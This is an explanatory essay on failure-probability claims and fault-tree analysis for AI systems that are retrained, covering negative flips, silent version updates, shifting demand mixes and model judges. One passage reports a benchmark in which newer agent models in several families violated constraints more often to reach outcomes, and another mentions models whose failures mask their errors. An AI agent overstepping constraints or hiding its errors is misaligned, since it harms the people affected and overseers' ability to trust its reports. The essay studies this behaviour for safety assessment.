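# Failure-probability claims for AI systems that are retrained

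## Failure probabilities, fault trees and retraining

A failure probability is the chance that a system fails to do its job when someone needs it to. Engineers estimate these probabilities for nuclear plants, aircraft and missiles to decide whether a design is safe enough. The failures that matter most are usually too rare to count directly, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results according to how the parts connect. The standard diagram for this is the fault tree, which dates from the early 1960s.

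Many systems now contain a part that learned its behaviour from examples, such as a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images or a language model that answers billing questions. Developers retrain these parts, and each retraining produces a somewhat different part. A fault tree calculation assumes, among other things, that parts still behave as they did when someone measured them. That assumption is fairly safe for a steel valve, but it needs to be justified for a retrained network.

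### Failure probability on demand

A demand is one occasion on which the system must do its job, such as one obstacle in the road or one customer conversation. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that the system meets in use: what comes up, and how often. The failure probability on demand is then a weighted sum, which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes in essence as

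P(failure) = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where x runs over all possible demands, P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a hypothetical billing assistant always handles late fees and refunds correctly and always gets closed accounts wrong. Its failure probability is 1% if closed accounts make up 1% of its conversations, and 20% if the same software is moved to a customer base where they make up 20%. The effect is large for real models too. Zhao cites an assessment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. With those scores, the formula gives a failure probability of about 13% for a user whose work is 90% the first kind of task and 10% the second, and about 41% for a user with the opposite mix.

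The formula also needs a procedure for telling failures from successes, which Zhao calls the oracle. For a language model, the oracle may be a human or another model that sometimes judges wrongly. For a system that works continuously, like a car on a motorway, a failure rate per hour or per mile usually replaces the probability per demand.

A frozen, deterministic program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state, so each F(x) is already settled. Its failures can still be given a probability because nobody has a full list of the inputs that trigger them, and nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains the same two kinds of uncertainty with a die. If the die is fair, the only uncertainty is which face comes up, and analysts call this uncertainty aleatory. If it might be loaded, the odds themselves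 are also uncertain, and analysts call this second uncertainty epistemic. For a program, a perfect list of failing inputs would remove the epistemic uncertainty but leave the aleatory part, because the next demand would still be a draw from the operational profile. Many language models also pick their words partly at random. F(x) is then a probability between 0 and 1, and the sum works as before.

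### Building and solving a fault tree

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the top event is that a vehicle fails to stop for an obstacle. The vehicle has a learned detector that looks for obstacles in camera images, an independent backup sensor that can also trigger the brakes, and the brakes themselves. With made-up numbers, all per obstacle:

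- the detector misses the obstacle: 1 in 1,000
- the backup sensor fails: 1 in 100
- the brakes fail: 1 in 1,000,000

These are the basic events, the smallest failures in the tree. The analyst has to get their probabilities from outside the tree. Gates connect the basic events to the top. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. Here the vehicle misses the obstacle altogether if the detector misses it AND the backup fails. The vehicle fails to stop if that happens OR the brakes fail.

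For an AND gate with inputs A and B, the probability of the output is P(A) times the probability of B given A. If A and B are independent, this is P(A) × P(B), and the whole benefit of a backup comes from this multiplication. For an OR gate, the probability of the output is P(A) + P(B) minus the probability that both happen, because the sum counts the overlap twice.

A small tree like this one needs nothing more, but analysts first reduce larger trees to their minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them leaves a group that no longer does. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes a common procedure for finding these sets. The analyst writes the top gate in a table with a single row, then replaces each gate with its inputs, keeping the inputs of an AND gate in the same row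 and giving each input of an OR gate its own row. When only basic events remain, the analyst deletes any row that contains all of another row. For the vehicle, the OR gate at the top produces two rows. The first expands into {detector misses, backup fails} and the second is {brakes fail}. These are the minimal cut sets, and either one is enough to keep the vehicle from stopping.

The usual arithmetic is to multiply within each cut set and add across them:

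- {detector misses, backup fails}: 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000
- {brakes fail}: 1 in 1,000,000
- total: 1.1 in 100,000

Adding slightly overstates the answer because it ignores the overlap, the case where all three fail at once. The overlap here is 1 in 100 billion, which is small enough to ignore. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) consider the sum accurate enough as long as the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1.

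Knowing which cut sets contribute most to the total is often more useful than knowing the total itself. About 91% of the vehicle's failure probability comes from the first cut set. Doubling the brakes' probability of failure raises the total from 1.1 to 1.2 in 100,000, while doubling the detector's probability of a miss raises it to 2.1. Real trees tend to be similarly lopsided. In Jahanian's worked example, a safety system with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves has seven minimal cut sets, and one of them (both valves failing) supplies about 95% of the total. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, fewer than a fifth of the basic events in many past analyses contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability. So it matters a good deal whether the part that keeps changing is one of the few that contribute most, as the detector is in the vehicle.

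Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that a fault tree does not model everything that could go wrong. It covers one top event and only the causes that the analyst thought realistic, so an omitted cause adds nothing to the calculated probability.

### Missiles, reactors and spacecraft

Fault tree analysis came out of the Minuteman programme, which built American intercontinental missiles. The contract required an analysis of how likely an inadvertent or faulty launch was. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in 1963, credits the idea to a launch control safety study that Bell Telephone Laboratories issued on 15 September 1962. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for aircraft engineers, also gives 1962, though Jahanian dates the method to 1961.

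The ground rules for Minuteman show the assumptions that fault-tree arithmetic relied on from the start. Contractors had to assume that failures occur at random, begin from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated", and follow each branch down to the level where they could readily substantiate a failure probability. The last rule is why a basic event is usually a part with a track record.

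Probabilistic risk assessment, the wider practice of calculating the chance of an accident from its component events, reached civilian industry through nuclear power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees together with event trees (diagrams that run from an initial mishap to its possible outcomes). It also credits the nuclear industry with developing the fault tree, but the two Boeing documents trace the fault tree to the missile programme.

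Early in the Apollo project, someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and the result was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### Where hardware numbers come from

A fault tree is only as reliable as the failure probabilities assigned to its basic events. For hardware, the best source is a long record of the same part doing the same job. Boeing recommends using the operating histories of similar systems with identical or similar components. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the sources from actual mission data on the component itself, through data on similar designs and laboratory life tests, down to standard reliability handbooks. For new technology, engineers have to use data from related systems. Paté-Cornell recounts that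 when engineers analysed the first nuclear power plants, the best experience available came from the reactors in the US Navy's early submarines.

The usual next step is to turn the record into a constant failure rate, λ, and calculate the probability of failure over a time t as 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. For example, a Space Shuttle data set lists a burst disk, a kind of pressure seal, with a rate of 2.55 external leaks per 100,000 hours. Over 217.5 hours of exposure, the probability of a leak is about 0.0055, or 1 in 180. The rate is uncertain, and the 95th percentile of its distribution in the data set is fifteen times the median. Even so, the assumption of a constant rate has a physical basis. Manufacturers run parts before use to remove the weak ones, operators replace the rest before they wear out, and in between, failures occur at a roughly steady rate.

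Failures of this kind are random hardware failures. Two valves from the same production line differ slightly in their metal and handling, and nobody can say which will stick first, but the number that stick each year out of a thousand is fairly predictable.

A design fault is a mistake in the plan, so every copy has it, and in software it causes a failure every time the triggering input and state occur. Software does not wear out, and its failures look random only because those conditions arise unpredictably. Some faults are triggered very rarely. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Counting bugs is therefore a poor guide to reliability, since fixing a hundred of those faults removes 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes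 a failure every five years removes 0.2.

A frozen neural network's failures fall mostly on the design side of this line. Every vehicle in a fleet that runs the same detector has the same blind spots, so all of them will miss a cyclist at an angle the network cannot handle. The detector's figure of 1 in 1,000 is a sum of the kind Zhao describes, over every obstacle that the fleet might meet, and it holds for that network and that mix of obstacles. An engineer can inspect ordinary software's source code and sometimes find a fault before it causes a failure, but a network consists of millions or billions of numerical parameters that cannot be read in this way. Jackson and colleagues see a related problem for risk assessment generally. The classical method assumes that analysts can name the ways of failing in advance, which fits poorly with language models that operate in open-ended settings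 and can fail in ways that mask their errors.

### What retraining changes

During training, a program repeatedly runs batches of examples through the network, calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced those errors. The same parameters process a cyclist at night and a lorry at noon, so retraining a detector because it misses the cyclists can unintentionally change how it handles the lorries. Engineers can often trace which inputs reach the lines changed by an ordinary software patch, but they have no comparable way to trace which inputs are affected by retraining a network.

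The effect can be large in image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of the network ResNet-152 that were trained on the same photographs and differed only in their random starting values. Each copy classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly between improvements and losses, as Yan and colleagues assume, then replacing one copy with the other corrects 5.2% of all answers and introduces an equal number of what they call negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

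The connection with failure probability is simple bookkeeping:

new failure probability = old failure probability + share of demands newly broken − share newly repaired

Suppose the old detector misses 1,000 obstacles in a million, and retraining repairs 700 of those misses but introduces 700 others. The miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, and the fault tree still gives 1.1 in 100,000, but most of the misses are now on obstacles that the previous version handled. An unchanged average on one operational profile therefore doesn't guarantee an unchanged average on another. If the new misses cluster in snow, for example, the failure probability has gone up in Norway and down in Spain.

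Developers can train a new model to stay closer to the old one. Yan and colleagues did this by penalizing departures from the old model's outputs during training, with extra weight on the images that the old model had classified correctly. For a smaller network than ResNet-152, this cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. But 2.35% is still far higher than the failure probabilities that safety engineers usually claim.

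Language models behave in the same way, even when the update is a clear improvement. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined successive releases of openly available models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. In the study's five main updates, average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points, but each new version also got some questions wrong that its predecessor had got right. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. In a school arithmetic problem, Qwen2.5 correctly calculated a teacher's weekly takings from her classes as $7,425, but Qwen3 answered $2,925.

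Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence in an answer predicted new failures after an update reasonably well for multiple-choice questions, less well for mathematics and unevenly for code. For code, it gave some warning in some updates and did no better than chance in others. Other warning signs did better on some tasks and updates and worse on others. Their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and were released between late 2023 and spring 2025, so the percentages probably do not carry over to today's much stronger systems. But the finding that an update can raise the average score and still introduce new failures does not depend on model size, and Yan and colleagues had already seen it in image classifiers.

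### Scheduled retraining, fine-tuning and continual learning

Developers update models in several ways, and these disturb a failure probability to different degrees.

In scheduled retraining, the developers gather fresh data, train a new model at set intervals and release it as a replacement. They may start from random values or from the old parameters, and they may also change the network's architecture. Nothing constrains the new model to behave like the old one unless the developers add something like the penalty above. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips in classification are most likely when an update adds new categories. However, scheduled retraining produces a distinct, dated version that an assessor can freeze and test before release.

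Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Some methods adjust every parameter, and others leave most of them fixed and train a small add-on. The new model generally begins close to the old one, which gives some reassurance, but a small average change in the parameters can still change the model's behaviour a lot on particular inputs. Developers also fine-tune language models on human preferences to make them more helpful or better behaved. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers have also used negative flips to measure regression from this kind of training.

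Continual learning means training a model on new data or new tasks over time while trying to preserve what it learned before. Its characteristic problem is forgetting, where training on new material worsens performance on the old. If the model learns during operation, it may never stop changing. A measured failure probability then describes a system that was already changing during the test, and the assessor has to decide how often to save a snapshot of the model and treat it as a version.

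A system can also change without any training. Zhao counts a language model's instructions, document retrieval, filters and request routing as part of the system being assessed, along with its parameters. Sclar and colleagues, whose experiments Zhao cites, changed only the formatting of prompts and found that one Llama 2 model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor who watches only for retraining would miss such a change.

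## Stating the claim and what must stay constant for it to hold

Nobody can check the statement "our billing assistant is 98% reliable" because it doesn't specify what counts as a failure, whose conversations go into the average, which version produced the figure or how much evidence there is. Two careful assessors could fill in these details differently and arrive at failure rates of 1% and 10% for the same software.

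Zhao gives an example of a falsifiable claim about a language-model assistant. The assistant reads a customer's account summary and the company's policy documents, answers billing questions and recommends escalation to a human, but cannot change the account. Paraphrased, the claim is that version v is acceptable for billing disputes from customers with operational profile P if, with 95% confidence, the probability that a conversation contains a failure of severity 3 or worse is below 2.5%. The decision holds for a stated period and within stated limits on change. The numbers are invented, but each phrase specifies something that people could otherwise argue about after seeing the results.

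### The parts of a claim

The demand is one conversation, which begins when a customer raises a new dispute and ends with an adequate answer, an escalation, the customer giving up, or the turn limit. The failure probability depends heavily on this choice of unit. If each reply independently has a 0.2% chance of containing a serious error, a conversation with ten replies has about a 2% chance of containing at least one, so vendors could advertise either figure for the same assistant.

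Severity 3 or worse covers materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information, and falsely telling the customer that the dispute is resolved. A clumsy sentence does not count. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would broaden the definition of failure to include unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as unauthorized actions, and correct answers that follow from invalid reasoning. They count it as a success when the assistant recognizes that it lacks the information and passes the case to a human.

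Whether escalation counts as failure can determine whether an update looks like an improvement. For example, out of 100 disputes, the old version might answer 90 correctly, escalate 8 and get 2 wrong, while the new version answers 94 correctly, escalates 1 and gets 5 wrong. The failure rate falls from 10% to 6% if escalation counts as failure, but rises from 2% to 5% if it counts as success. Real models have changed in this way. Zhao cites a comparison by Zhou and colleagues in which models tuned to follow instructions were right more often, but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers.

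The operational profile P gives the frequency of each kind of dispute. Pan and colleagues also ask for an operating envelope that sets the claim's limits: the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools the system relies on, the expected drift and any hostile conditions. Version v means the whole configuration, including permissions. Zhao gives the scoring rubric and the judge their own version numbers because a new judge can change the measured failure rate even when the service stays the same.

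In the claim, 2.5% is the limit on the service's failure probability, while 95% describes the strength of the assessor's evidence. In Zhao's illustration, the estimated failure probability is 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the claim. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give those figures. The true probability may well be below 2.5%, and if failures continued at the same rate, about 1,500 conversations would bring the bound under the limit.

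Finally, the claim expires. Zhao wants it to have a review date and a list of changes that bring the review forward. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence remains valid only while the conditions behind it are materially unchanged, so developers should document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. It is difficult to know what a change affects. The calculation relies on six things staying the same: the version, the mix of demands, the way of judging failure, the independence of trials, the dependence between components, and the list of possible failures.

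### The same version

The F(x) in the sum for the failure probability describes one version of the system, so the assessor needs to know that the version in service is the one that was tested. This is hard to establish for a language model that runs on someone else's computers.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer version identifiers, but only two publish which dated version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months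 apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Using a fixed model identifier helps, but it may not keep everything constant. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude model whose identifier Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One component of the model's bias halved while a related component was unchanged. The software that serves a model can change even when the model does not, and a single summary score can miss the effect.

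The best check that Abraham and Bucknall found is at Replicate, a hosting company that labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so the code changes when the contents do. On other services, an assessor can ask the same questions at regular intervals and record the dates. The assessor also needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in their 2023 study of ChatGPT that the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

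### Why previous use counts only for the same software

Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, an element with a good enough operating record can qualify as "proven in use", but the record has to come from the specific configuration that engineers want to reuse. For software, a statistical argument from previous use requires exactly the same program.

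If a shutdown program fails on a demand with probability p, the chance that it handles 3,000 independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)^3,000, which is about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000. After such a run, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is no worse than 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the same program handled all 3,000 demands and that the demands all came from the same profile. If the developers replaced the program after demand 2,000, the first 2,000 demands tested the old program. The new program has a record of 1,000 demands, which supports a bound of only about 1 in 330 at the same confidence.

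Hardware engineers can pool operating records across replacements because a new valve from the same production line is another draw from the same population, but a new version of a program is a new design. The old version's record puts an upper bound on that version's failure probability. It gives no information about the share of demands that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not, because the faults that cause those failures did not exist while the record was accumulating. Engineers have to measure that share for a retrained network.

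### How much updates break

In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Average accuracy was 70.5%, but the second model of a pair misclassified 5.5% of the cases that the first had classified correctly.

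They then imitated a common kind of update, in which developers add a lot of lower-quality data. The first version of a character reader learned from 4,960 clean images. The second learned from 24,800 images, with 25% label noise that swapped look-alikes such as the letter "o" and the digit "0". Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital letter Z fell from 79% to 21%, although the noise had not affected its labels. Because the noise was artificial, the size of these losses is weak evidence about ordinary updates, but the results show that accuracy on a single category can fall sharply while overall accuracy rises.

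A 2023 study of ChatGPT brought the problem to wide attention. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that the study found GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. These figures are averages for a single task. To see how performance on individual questions changed, researchers have to separate real change from the randomness in a model's answers.

Cacioli tested models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each question ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, small models from Meta, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It did worse in physics and better in the other three subjects. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points and the newer model did worse on 12.7% of questions, though Cacioli's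 statistical check found that chance could produce that many losses.

The repeated runs also show that single runs are unreliable. For the Llama pair, comparing one run of each version flagged 329 questions as changed, but a quarter of those flags were noise, and the comparison missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. That is a reason for caution about the figures from Sheng and Lu, who ran each question once, with the models always choosing the most likely next word. In their test of 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points but lost 365 of the 1,245 answers that had been correct, which is a newly broken share of about 12% of all questions. The losses varied a lot by task, and in school arithmetic the update lost only 2.6% of previously correct answers.

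All these models are small. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, with identical settings. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate differed between versions by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. They shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many such changes chance would produce, and found essentially none.

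| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

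So the pattern is not limited to small models. A claim about a real service should not use the percentages themselves, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A billing assistant that handles 98% of its conversations properly would probably see fewer reversals, but far fewer would be acceptable. If the limit is 2.5%, an update that newly breaks 1% of conversations and repairs none uses up two fifths of it.

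Newer models can regress in safety as well as accuracy. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Its measure of unsafe behaviour improved in five families and worsened in four. Grok and GPT worsened most clearly, by 22.8 and 14.9 percentage points respectively.

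### Checking an update against its predecessor

The usual check is a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that developers rerun after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the suite from core workflows and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, its provider, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking changes, or the document collection gets a major update. Reviewers look for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and increased bias. The new outputs need not match the old ones word for word.

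*RADE* (2026) adds a second, fresh set of cases and a simple statistic:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here g is the type of outcome a version produces for request x, such as answering, declining, escalating or authorizing an action. D is the share of requests on which the type changes. Those requests are the ones worth reviewing, and some of the changes will be improvements. D does not count requests that both versions answer but only the new version gets wrong, so *RADE* also scores answers for correctness.

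A stricter version of D, which counts every difference in response, would give the assessor a firm limit on how much the failure probability can change between versions. If two deterministic versions respond identically to all but 0.3% of demands, their failure probabilities cannot differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. The limit holds only if the 0.3% is measured on demands drawn from the operational profile, not on a regression suite full of past failures. The stricter D is of little use for a chatbot that phrases everything slightly differently after each update. It suits components with few possible outputs, such as a detector that reports either an obstacle or a clear road.

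### The same mix of demands

The two GPT-4o scores in the first section, which showed how much the mix of demands matters, come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The model got 90.9% right on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2% on multiple-choice questions from high-school reading tests. Its failure rates were therefore 9.1% and 44.8%. For a user with 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second,

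0.8 × 9.1% + 0.2 × 44.8% ≈ 16%

and for a user with the opposite mix,

0.2 × 9.1% + 0.8 × 44.8% ≈ 38%

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests, which gives failure probabilities of 11% and 15% under the two mixes. It is much less sensitive to the mix because its two failure rates are close together. With two kinds of demand, the change in the failure probability equals the change in the mix multiplied by the gap between the two failure rates. The assessor can use this to set the "limits on change" in Zhao's claim. If the failure probability can rise by one percentage point before the claim fails, GPT-4o's mix can shift by at most 2.8 percentage points towards the harder questions, and Sonnet 4.5's by almost 17.

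An update can cause such a shift by itself, because people use a better tool for harder work. Suppose a new version cuts the failure rate from 9.1% to 8% on easier questions and from 44.8% to 40% on harder ones, and users respond by raising the share of harder questions from 20% to 40%. The overall failure probability then rises from 16% to 21%, although the new version is better at both kinds of question.

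To check the mix, the assessor takes a sample of recent demands, sorts them into the claim's categories and recalculates the sum with the new weights. If the weights are uncertain, the result should be a range. For example, if harder questions make up between 20% and 30% of demands, GPT-4o's failure probability is between 16% and 20%. Recalculation works only if the categories are fine enough. Zhao distinguishes how often a demand occurs from how users express it, since the same billing question can arrive in different words, layouts and languages, and the system may fail more often on some forms than others. If the update brings in users who write differently, the failure rate within each category can change even if the categories' frequencies stay the same.

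### The same way of judging failure

Xu and Wu scored the instruction-following test twice. GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points worse under looser scoring, which forgives certain differences in format. Both results are correct, because a badly formatted reply is a failure if another program has to read it but may not be if a person does. An assessor who changed the scoring rule between versions could therefore make the deterioration appear or disappear.

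The rule can also change without anyone intending it, because many developers now use one language model to judge another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade search results from 0 to 3 for relevance. They kept the instructions and the search results the same and swapped in newer models. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions, and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another.

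The effect on a failure rate is easy to calculate. If the service truly fails with probability p, and the judge catches a share s of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good outcomes, then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the true failure rate is 2%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations will flag about 2.8% of all conversations. If an update then raises the true rate to 3%, and a new judge introduced at the same time catches only 60% of failures but wrongly flags the same 1% of good conversations, the measured rate will still be about 2.8%, even though failures have become 50% more common.

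The assessor can guard against this by keeping the old judge for the comparison, or by having the new judge rescore stored conversations from the old version. Both help separate a change in the service from a change in the judge, but a judge can be better at spotting one version's mistakes than another's. Zhao therefore recommends that experts audit a sample of cases, so that the assessor can estimate s and f and include their uncertainty in the result. Agreement among several model judges can't replace this audit, because the judges may share a bias.

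### Independent trials

The 5% figure for 3,000 clean demands comes from multiplying 3,000 probabilities together, which is valid only if the outcomes are independent. The outcomes of conversations are often not independent. For example, if the assistant retrieves an outdated refund policy on Tuesday, every refund conversation that day may go wrong. Zhao notes that in such cases 2,000 responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

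An update can make failures cluster when they didn't before. A version that retains information from earlier conversations can carry a misunderstanding from one to the next, and a new cache can serve one bad answer to many customers. The average failure rate may stay the same while the confidence bound becomes too tight.

The model also becomes dependent on the test when developers find failures in a regression suite and train the next version to fix them. That version's score on the suite then overstates how well it will do on new demands. The fresh cases in *RADE*'s procedure protect against this, as long as developers replace each case once they have learned from it.

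To check for clustering, the assessor can divide the trials into batches, for example by day, and compare the variance in failures per batch with the mean. With a failure rate of 1.8% and independent trials, batches of 100 conversations should average 1.8 failures, with a variance of about 1.8. If the variance is 6, the failures are clustered. The assessor then needs to know which customer, document or incident the failures share, and can find out only if the logs record it. Statistical methods for correlated tests also require a description of the correlation, and an update can change the correlation.

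### The same dependence between components

The fault tree in the first section multiplied the detector's miss probability by the backup sensor's failure probability, which assumes that the two components fail independently on a single demand. If an update makes more of the detector's misses occur in fog, where the backup also performs poorly, the product will underestimate the probability that both fail, even if each component's overall failure rate is unchanged. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the failures are independent under the given conditions, and cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

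A component can also depend on which errors another component makes. Srivastava and colleagues imagined a finance department that uses the character reader to process receipts and a blacklist to catch fake company names such as "G00gle", with zeros in place of the letter "o". The blacklist works only if the reader can tell a zero from an "o". The update improved the reader's average accuracy and left the blacklist unchanged, but it raised the calculated chance of misreading "G00gle" from 85% to 99%, and of misreading another fake name, "Nlke", from 55% to 86%. These calculations use the reader's accuracy on each character and assume that errors on different characters are independent.

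Testing the detector or the reader alone will not reveal whether an update has made them fail together more often. The assessor has to run the connected system on the same demands before and after the update and count the joint failures. Joint failures are rare in a good system, so this count needs many more demands than a test of either component.

### The same list of possible failures

An update can add failures that the fault tree does not include. If the developers let the billing assistant issue refunds, it can pay the wrong customer. The old tree omits this failure because the old assistant could not change the accounts.

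A newer version of a model can also fail in new ways without gaining new capabilities. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual comparison of Claude models on programming tasks. Some newer versions raised a different type of error from the one the surrounding software expected, one wrapped its output in extra data, and one wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. A person might fix any of these in a minute, but an automated system that passes the output straight to another program could stop working. A system can fail even when none of its components fails in the ordinary sense. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

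No test can show that a list of failure causes is complete, but an assessor can require the failure log to include a "none of the above" category and check whether that category's share of failures grows after an update. When an update adds a tool, a permission or a new group of users, the analysts should work through the causes again from the top event before they recalculate anything.

### Classical risk assessment also deals with change

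A risk analyst could fairly object that hardware changes too. Valves corrode, operators repair pumps, and nuclear plants revise their risk models as new data come in. The methods have long allowed for this. The Weibull model, for example, lets the failure rate depend on age:

h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β − 1)

η sets the time scale, and β sets how the failure rate changes with age. If β = 1, the rate is constant; if β = 2, it doubles when the age doubles. Repair models reset the part's age to zero if the repair makes it as good as new, or leave its failure rate unchanged if the repair only gets it running again. Pan and colleagues apply this approach to AI by treating retraining as a repair and comparing failures before and after it.

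A failure-probability claim does not require a constant failure rate. Ageing models allow the rate to change, but they work because wear is gradual and physical, so last year's measurements limit what this year's rate can be. Retraining has no comparable limit, so it can raise or lower the failure rate in one step and break things that had worked perfectly. It also changes every copy at once, whereas the valves in a plant wear out at different times and the early failures give warning of the later ones.

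Periodic re-estimation has a different problem because it can be too slow to keep up with retraining. Suppose a system meets 1,000 relevant demands a month and its developers retrain it monthly. Even if it never fails, the evidence for each version supports an upper bound on failure probability of only about 1 in 330 by the time that version is replaced. Pooling a year of records would give a much lower bound, but it would describe a mixture of twelve versions, eleven of them already out of service.

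Classical practice has another procedure that fits retraining better. When engineers replace a pump with a different type, they treat the replacement as a design change and reopen the analysis to see which failure probabilities and connections it affects, rather than extending the old pump's ageing curve. Retraining is also a design change, but it may happen every month, and it is hard to tell which parts of the analysis still hold. Treating a long series of updates as repairs and fitting a trend to them avoids reopening the analysis each time, but it assumes that the next update will resemble the previous ones, so the process that produces the model must stay constant instead of the model itself.

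## Putting a learned component into a fault tree

An analyst needs a source for the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 that the vehicle's fault tree used for the detector. A valve's failure probability comes from the record of similar valves. Engineers often assign no failure probability to ordinary software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead require more rigorous development where a failure would have worse effects. This approach doesn't suit a learned detector, which will make some mistakes however carefully its developers work. Researchers have proposed at least three ways of estimating a learned detector's failure probability, which differ in how much of the work can be reused after retraining.

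### Random misses and a voting gate

Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A camera films the view ahead while the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs, and a simple rule determines whether the crew is warned. The pilots remain the main protection, so the safety assessment treats a missing warning as a minor failure. The fault tree allows the sign detection to fail in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

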